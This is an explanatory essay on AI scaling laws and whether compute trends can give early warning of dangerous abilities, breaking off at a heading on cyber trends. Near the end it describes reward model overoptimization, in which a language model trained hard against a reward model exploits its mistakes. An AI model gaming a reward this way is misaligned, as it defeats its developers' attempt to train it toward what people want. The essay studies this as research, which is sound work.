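# The safety and governance benefits of publicly known AI scaling laws

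## What scaling laws say and what was published

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates an AI model's error to its number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Most public discussion concerns two sets of these formulas for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one in January 2020, and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the other in March 2022.

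A developer with such a formula can train a series of small models, fit a trend to their errors, and estimate how well a model a hundred times larger will do before paying to train it. Outsiders can do some of the same arithmetic. Forecasters have used scaling laws to estimate when powerful AI might arrive, legislators have written computation thresholds into law, and AI companies have tied safety tests to increases in computation. Competing developers read the same papers, which gave them both a reason to build larger models and a method for doing so. Whether publication has made the world safer depends a good deal on which facts became public, since "scaling laws" is a loose name for several of them.

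### Loss, parameters and training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

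Loss measures a model's prediction error, which training reduces. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1 means about 37%.

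Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives it as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the model takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Anyone who knows a model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on can therefore estimate its training compute.

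### The power laws of 2020

OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), the company's own page for the Kaplan paper, carries the date 23 January 2020. The experiments behind the paper were simple in design. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and recorded the loss each time. When they plotted loss against scale with logarithmic axes, the points fell on straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law: every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. For training compute *C*, their law is

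$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where the constant C_c is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula holds for a developer who has enough data and picks the best model size for the budget.

For 3,100 petaflop-days of compute, close to what GPT-3 needed, C_c/C is 100,000 and the formula gives a loss of 100,000^0.05, or 1.78. With ten times the compute, the ratio falls to 10,000 and the loss to 1.58, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token from about 17% to about 20%. Any tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute.

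Progress along this curve takes a lot of compute, but the new finding was that it is steady. The fits held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. The team found separate power laws for parameters (exponent 0.076) and data (0.095), and saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end. Design mattered much less than they might have expected. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 shifted the loss only slightly, with the number of parameters held fixed. They could also extrapolate from the early part of a training run to estimate roughly the result of a much longer one.

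These laws are curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to data, so "law" is a generous word. They warn that the constants depend on the training text and how it is tokenized, and they note that the loss must eventually flatten out. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called it unclear why loss follows a power law. It credits Hestness and colleagues with observing predictable scaling as early as 2017.

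### How to split a budget, and the Chinchilla correction

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the extra compute for a bigger model. In their fits, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. Ten times the compute would then train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the building of very large models such as GPT-3 to this conclusion. By early 2022, the largest ordinary language models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and nearly all had been trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

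Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been using compute inefficiently by training models that were too large on too little text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not make full use of the text and larger ones saw too little of it. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.49, and the best amount of data as compute to the power of 0.51. A separate method based on whole training curves gave 0.50 for each. Model size and data should therefore increase in equal proportion as the compute budget grows.

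OpenAI's team had reached a different answer partly because of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, which normally shrinks as training nears its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and recorded losses along the way. Halfway through a run, the model has not yet had its fine adjustments, so its loss is worse than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they are and led the team to favor larger models too strongly. Most of OpenAI's runs also used smaller models than DeepMind's, and the best split between model size and data changes somewhat with scale.

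Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula with three terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can predict the next word of a human text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The third is the extra loss from limited training text, and it shrinks as *D* grows. The 2020 law had no term like *E*.

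The published constants turned out to be off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, noticed that DeepMind's formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of its flagship model. DeepMind had trained that model on 20 tokens per parameter, and its two other methods also gave about 20. The Epoch AI researchers rebuilt 240 usable data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each run's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour, then refitted the formula.

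| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

Two mistakes explained the gap. DeepMind rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training text of 100 billion tokens. Its fitting software also averaged the errors instead of summing them, so the search stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had fewer than 500. Outsiders could find these mistakes because DeepMind had published the chart. The corrected fit puts the best ratio back at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the mistakes affected the constants but not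 the practical advice.

DeepMind had tested that advice. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, and gives Chinchilla about 0.08 for each. The total loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it had a quarter as many parameters.

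The floor limits how much extra compute can lower the loss. At Chinchilla's scale, ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, would reduce the two penalties by about a third but the total loss by less than 3%. The 2020 formula, which has no floor, predicts an 11% reduction for the same increase. Predictions far beyond the scale of the experiments therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula and on the noise in its constants. At 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

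Researchers are still working on the formulas. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes DeepMind's fitting procedure as widely used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a form that combines features of the OpenAI and DeepMind versions and mostly extrapolates better. In one test, the new form cut the error for models larger than those used in the fit by about two-thirds, but it did hardly any better at the farthest extrapolation.

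### Five pieces of public knowledge

The phrase "publicly known scaling laws" can mean any of five things, which became public at different times. The later discussion of who benefited depends on distinguishing them.

1. Loss falls predictably with scale. OpenAI established this for language models in 2020.
2. The exponents, which give the size of the improvement for each increase in scale. OpenAI published them in 2020, DeepMind revised them in 2022, and Epoch AI corrected DeepMind's in 2024.
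3. The recipe for splitting compute between model size and data. OpenAI's version of 2020 favoured size, and DeepMind replaced it with equal scaling in 2022. As Besiroglu and colleagues note, Google's report on its PaLM 2 model (2023) confirmed equal scaling, and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) found roughly the same, with fewer tokens per parameter when the data are of higher quality.
4. How much compute each model used. Until 2022 developers usually disclosed enough to calculate it, and Hoffmann and colleagues could list the size and training tokens of models from five different developers. OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Two months later Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Meta went on publishing such details for its LLaMA models.
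5. How tested abilities move with compute. Loss on ordinary text does not directly give a model's skill at chemistry or programming, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, stresses that the original laws cover only the prediction of text like the training text. Most of the public knowledge here comes from outside the leading companies. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

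The predictability of loss, the exponents and the recipe have been available to everyone since 2022 and can't be withdrawn, though the companies may now have better versions of their own. Compute figures and trends in ability, which OpenAI and Google have stopped publishing, become outdated with each new generation of models.

### Effective compute and the pace of algorithms

Compute totals from different years are hard to compare because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual correction, which is to multiply training compute by the efficiency gain to get effective compute. If better algorithms and data let a developer use 10²⁴ operations to reach performance that used to take 10²⁵, the gain is 10 and the run's effective compute is 10²⁵ operations.

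The gain from better methods is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated it by assuming that a model's ability equals *k* × log(training compute) + *b*, where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To isolate *k*, they needed groups of models that differed only in scale, and they had enough data for only three, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* had been rising by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore reduces the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate varies widely between families, from 4× a year using LLaMA 2 alone to 20× using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×.

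Other estimates also vary widely. An earlier study by Ho and others, from 2024, covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and estimated about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the same result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives the highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

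| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest route to abilities that already exist | 16× to 60× | |

Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI tracks the models that reach a given level with the least compute. These may be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model, and MIRI's count then leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models. MIRI's measure is more relevant to predicting how soon a less wealthy developer can copy an existing ability, but it is too high for predicting how far the leaders will get next year, because distillation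 does not help anyone reach a level that no model has reached before.

A deeper problem is that the gain may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations one at a time from small models. Even with results from the wider literature, they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest appeared when they extrapolated to large runs, and it came chiefly from the move to the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, and the switch from OpenAI's recipe to DeepMind's. That would make the Chinchilla paper, which any developer could read for free, one of the largest efficiency gains of the period. However, this conclusion about runs of roughly 10²³ operations is extrapolated from runs that stopped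 at 10¹⁸.

This uncertainty affects estimates of overall progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from higher spending and 3× from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10× yearly growth in effective compute. Replacing the 3× with Epoch AI's 10× gives about 37×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 2× to 6×, which together imply yearly growth of 10× to 30×.

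### Reinforcement learning and inference

The 2020 and 2022 laws describe pre-training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning and inference scaling to improve models afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Inference scaling means running more computation each time someone uses the model, usually by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it published one chart for each method. Both showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line as compute grew on a logarithmic axis, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes.

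The slopes can still be read because each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while more inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more inference. A later OpenAI chart for o3 fits this, with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raising the score from 26% to 88%. Published comparisons suggest that 100 times more pre-training has about the same effect as 1,000 times more inference. Because reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching that effect would take about a million times more of it.

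Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless took little extra compute at first, because it started from so small a base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

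These ratios come from a handful of charts, mostly from one company and one kind of test, and they assume the algorithms of the time. Epoch AI points to a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. A slope that changes with each new method is a weaker basis for prediction than the pre-training trend in OpenAI's experiments, where only single-layer models and those with extreme ratios of depth to width deviated much. Epoch AI also notes that too little compute data for the later stages of training is public to work out a growth trend, so outsiders cannot easily check the slope.

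Inference scaling breaks the link between training compute and ability in another way. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Most of o1's improvement over its predecessor came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make a fixed level of performance about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year. But the same trained model, with the same training compute, can now score 20% or 80% on the same exam depending on how much inference compute its user buys.

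## Whether scale can give early warning of dangerous abilities

Early warning means predicting a model's dangerous abilities before training, early enough for someone to change the training run, delay it or prepare for the result. Testing a finished model is a separate safeguard. A test can reveal that a model is good at breaking into computer systems, but by then someone could steal or misuse it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates. Extending that trend gives a rough date by which some model will reach a given level, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will produce.

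Scaling laws allow a more specific forecast, because a developer chooses the compute budget in advance. The argument that they can warn of danger has four premises:

1. A developer can predict a model's loss from its scale.
2. A given loss corresponds to a given set of abilities.
3. Forecasters can learn that correspondence from smaller models.
4. Someone looks at the forecast and acts on it in time.

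Whether people will act in time depends on companies and governments, so experiments on models cannot settle it. Researchers have tested the other premises, and the evidence for them gets weaker further down the list.

### Predicting loss before training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much for trial and error, so the company built training methods meant to behave in the same way at every size. It then fitted a formula to much smaller models, some of which had used only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

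$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is a floor like the *E* in DeepMind's formula. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The prediction used no partial results from the training run and was highly accurate.

OpenAI could do this because it controlled the whole series of models. Outsiders have less to work with. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small the models can be for the method to work. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model of 268 million. The laws held, but only after a long search through hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer picks before training. With 4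 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a rough one appeared, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group can run that search. But the results don't support predictions far beyond the sizes tested. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged further out, because each fit implied a different floor. When they compared two language model designs, which one looked better beyond the sizes they had trained depended on whether they assumed that the two shared a floor.

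A developer that keeps its methods fixed can predict loss well even when compute grows by a factor of thousands, while an outsider with small models can predict it only for models up to perhaps ten times larger, with growing error after that.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A model's dangerous abilities are much harder to predict from a scaling curve than its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described large models as an odd combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%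 on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, while the full-size Gopher scored 60%.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that a model's performance on one task can change quickly while its average performance changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model does. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season. Forecasts also cover only the abilities that someone thought to measure. The paper notes that a language model accepts any input, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found inputs that got it to discuss anything they liked.

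*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Scores stay near chance up to some scale and then climb well above chance. The paper lists dozens of examples and concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, which matters for early warning.

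Flat performance across model sizes can mislead forecasters. Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes, which took around 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations to train. The GPT-3 team suspected that the model's design or training objective was responsible, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it did better than chance. Someone forecasting from GPT-3's results could have had a plausible reason to think that more scale would not produce the ability.

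The scale at which an ability appears also changes as methods improve. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same improvement in smaller models with a different design.

#### The dispute over metrics

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". A metric that marks each answer either right or wrong, for example, is discontinuous. When they scored the same models with continuous metrics, the curves were mostly smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that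 Schaeffer and his colleagues still allowed for some genuine jumps.

Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and errors are independent. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute adds eight percentage points to the model's accuracy on each token. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the per-token accuracy raised to the power of 20.

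| Training compute | Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 58% | 0.002% |
| 10× | 66% | 0.02% |
| 100× | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1,000× | 82% | 1.9% |
| 10,000× | 90% | 12% |
| 100,000× | 98% | 67% |

On a test with 200 questions, the three smallest models would most likely score zero or close to it. The score would then rise from 2% to 12% to 67% in two steps. Per-token accuracy rose by eight points at every step, so plotting it instead would have shown the improvement from the start.

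*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the idea in general form. Suppose a model's underlying score rises steadily with its scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, and a test records a success only when that score passes a threshold τ. The recorded ability then switches on where

$$\log s = \frac{\tau - b}{a}$$

A forecaster who has measured *a* and *b* on small models, and who knows τ, can calculate the scale at which the jump will happen. This is fairly easy for arithmetic, where an answer is right when every digit is right. It is much harder to say how reliable a model must be at each step before it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The novice needs every step to work, so the jump in whole-answer accuracy is the dangerous event even if a smoother metric exists. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that such a jump can have a gradual cause, which makes forecasting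 possible in principle, but someone still has to find the right gradual measure and threshold beforehand.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress, and they measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their emergent tasks. The loss was improving even in small models whose scores were flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that scores jump on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

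Later work has found cases of emergence that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. They replaced right-or-wrong accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and then with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during the training of one small model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*,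 however, cites Lu and others, who attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language, and learning from the examples in the prompt.

Early warning depends more on finding a leading indicator in time than on whether emergence is "real." Wei and colleagues had an indicator that changed smoothly with scale, but they still could not predict the scale at which performance would jump.

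#### What a given loss tells you

Du's threshold does suggest that loss and ability are linked, and Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger version of the link. They cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as they learned from the same text. But developers change their training text between generations, and each change breaks this correspondence. Even when it holds, it applies only to models with equal loss, so it can't show which abilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

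Direct forecasts of test scores from compute have a mixed record. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and performance on some tasks falls with scale before it improves.

Test scores are also imperfect evidence of abilities. Kearns notes that models may have seen the questions during training, that answer keys contain errors, and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem or rephrasing a question can shift a score sharply. Correctly predicting a benchmark score therefore does not tell a forecaster what the model will do for a persistent malicious user.

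### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

OpenAI tried to predict an ability as well as a loss, and the way it did so fits the example above. The ability was writing short Python functions, which the HumanEval benchmark tests. The team found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, followed a rough power law in compute:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

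A rise in pass rate from 0.002% to 0.02% is barely visible on an ordinary chart, but it changes the logarithm as much as a rise from 2% to 20%. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reports that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

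The method has a large limitation because it takes the logarithm of the pass rate, which must be above zero. The team therefore kept only problems that every model in the series could solve at least once, given many attempts. In the table above, the smallest model would need about 54,000 attempts per success. If small models never show an ability, there is no data to fit, yet a warning would be most useful for those abilities.

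The same OpenAI report gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. In this test, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he happens to win. He should not have taken it, because on average he would lose $89. The worked examples in the prompt all have correct answers, but they are misleading because a model could also get them right by looking only at whether the person won. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models start out near chance on this task and fall below chance at around 10²² operations of training compute. Larger models are more confident in the wrong answer. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it.

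#### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) presents a way to predict abilities that small models do not show. Snell and colleagues give each small model extra training on examples of the task, which can draw out an ability that would otherwise appear only in a larger model. More examples can draw it out of a weaker model. They repeat this over many models and amounts of data, and fit a curve that stays flat until pre-training loss crosses a threshold and then bends upward. Their "emergence law" describes how the threshold moves with the amount of extra data. Extending it back to almost no data gives the loss at which a model should have the ability with only a few examples in its prompt. An ordinary scaling law then converts that loss into the training compute needed to reach it.

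This method is attractive as a warning system because, unlike the others, it tests what a small model can do when someone tries hard to bring out the ability. But it needs a task that someone has already defined and good examples of that task. These are easy to get for arithmetic or exam questions. For designing a weapon, the forecaster would have to collect successful designs and train models on them, which few people outside a government would want to do.

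#### Reading abilities off a compute budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate attainable benchmark scores directly from pre-training compute, without using the loss. They gathered about 5,000 existing test results for openly available models from 2022 onwards and evaluated some 2,400 more models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute that 98% of models should fall beneath. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated attainable score is 83% for following precise instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

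They then fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked it against the models of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a good result for a method that uses only public data, though compute contributed less to it than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve was off by 2.2 points on later models, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6.

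Mathematics was an exception to this pattern, as the attainable score at the same compute kept rising, mainly among the largest models. In a related analysis by parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 3% on the hard mathematics test at the start of their data and 94% at the end. Scores on a broad test of knowledge rose from 15% to 52% over the same period. Developers had learned better ways to train models after pre-training, so a warning based on size alone would have missed almost all of the gain.

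The study is also limited as evidence for early warning because the researchers compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both covered, to avoid extrapolating. Their result shows that the line for most abilities does not shift over a few months. It does not test whether the line extends to a model ten times larger than any so far, which is the case a safety team cares about. The researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training method could raise the score attainable with a given amount of compute, and that forecasters would discover this when newer models started scoring above the line.

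### Warnings during training and before release

Two further methods give notice later than early warning in the strict sense, but still before the public meets the model.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear within a training run. The ability comes from an induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe trained 30 very small models (two layers each) with the same settings and different random starting points. The induction head appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the models developed it in almost the same order as they had formed the simpler component (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run.

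His comparison is discouraging for anyone hoping to use loss as an alarm. The best possible rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median notice was 50 steps, so it detected the change while it was happening.

The study is unusually strict because Howe recorded his rules in a public repository before each test and then applied them to new models. Intervals of 300 steps caught the event in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. To count false alarms, he also built models that could never acquire the ability. There were no false alarms at first, but when he invented a language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn to copy. Requiring a second signal, an early rise in the copying behaviour itself, removed the false alarms.

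Howe's study has a single author and tested one ability in tiny models on one graphics card, and no third party held the pre-registered plans. Howe says he has not shown that the method would work on the largest models. The method requires knowing which internal component comes before the ability, and nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how these systems work, reports that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the growth in what models can do. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it does not have 30 related runs on which to calibrate an alarm.

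*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) deals with a different kind of scale, the number of questions people ask a finished model. A developer might test a few thousand questions before release and then face millions every day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can appear in use. For each test question, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then use the statistics of extreme values, which engineers also use for floods, to predict how high the worst probability will be among many more questions.

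In a simplified case, the worst of 100 test questions has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If every tenfold increase in questions keeps raising this chance tenfold, the worst of 10 million questions will have a one-in-ten chance. A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 questions once would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing the harmful answer.

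The forecast assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. This assumption is weakest for people deliberately trying to break a model, because they do not ask ordinary questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also track the highest probability of the harmful behaviour on any question while a model is in use, to see how much longer it can run at low risk. Both the forecast and the monitoring require someone to specify the harmful behaviour first.

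### A scaling law for a safety failure

One line of work applies scaling laws to a training failure instead of an ability. After pre-training, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

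Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let one fixed reward model play the part of the true preferences and trained other, less accurate reward models to imitate it. They could then watch the true score while the language model optimised the imitation. It rises and then falls. For training by reinforcement learning, the curve is

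$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the curve comes back to zero at *d* = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the true score peaks at a distance of 2.7, and by 7.4 the model is no better than before the training started. Beyond that it is worse, even if the reward model keeps giving it higher marks.

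This is a scaling law because α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model. A developer can measure them on small reward models, estimate where the peak will be for a larger one, and use that estimate to decide how far to train.

Later work has extended the formula and found limits to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers newer methods that train directly on people's choices and have no reward model to exploit. The true score, as judged by the AI model GPT-4, still rises and then falls. The formula had half the error of one simpler alternative, but a quadratic curve in *d* fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. The paper also found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length. The amount of preference data is harder to account for than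 the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law.

This is the closest thing in the literature to a published formula for a safety problem, but its weakness is that it relies on a stand-in for human preferences. Developers of real products have no perfect judge, so they have to estimate α and β from samples of human opinion. Those samples are least reliable on hard questions, where people struggle to tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good.

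### The cyber trend that sped up

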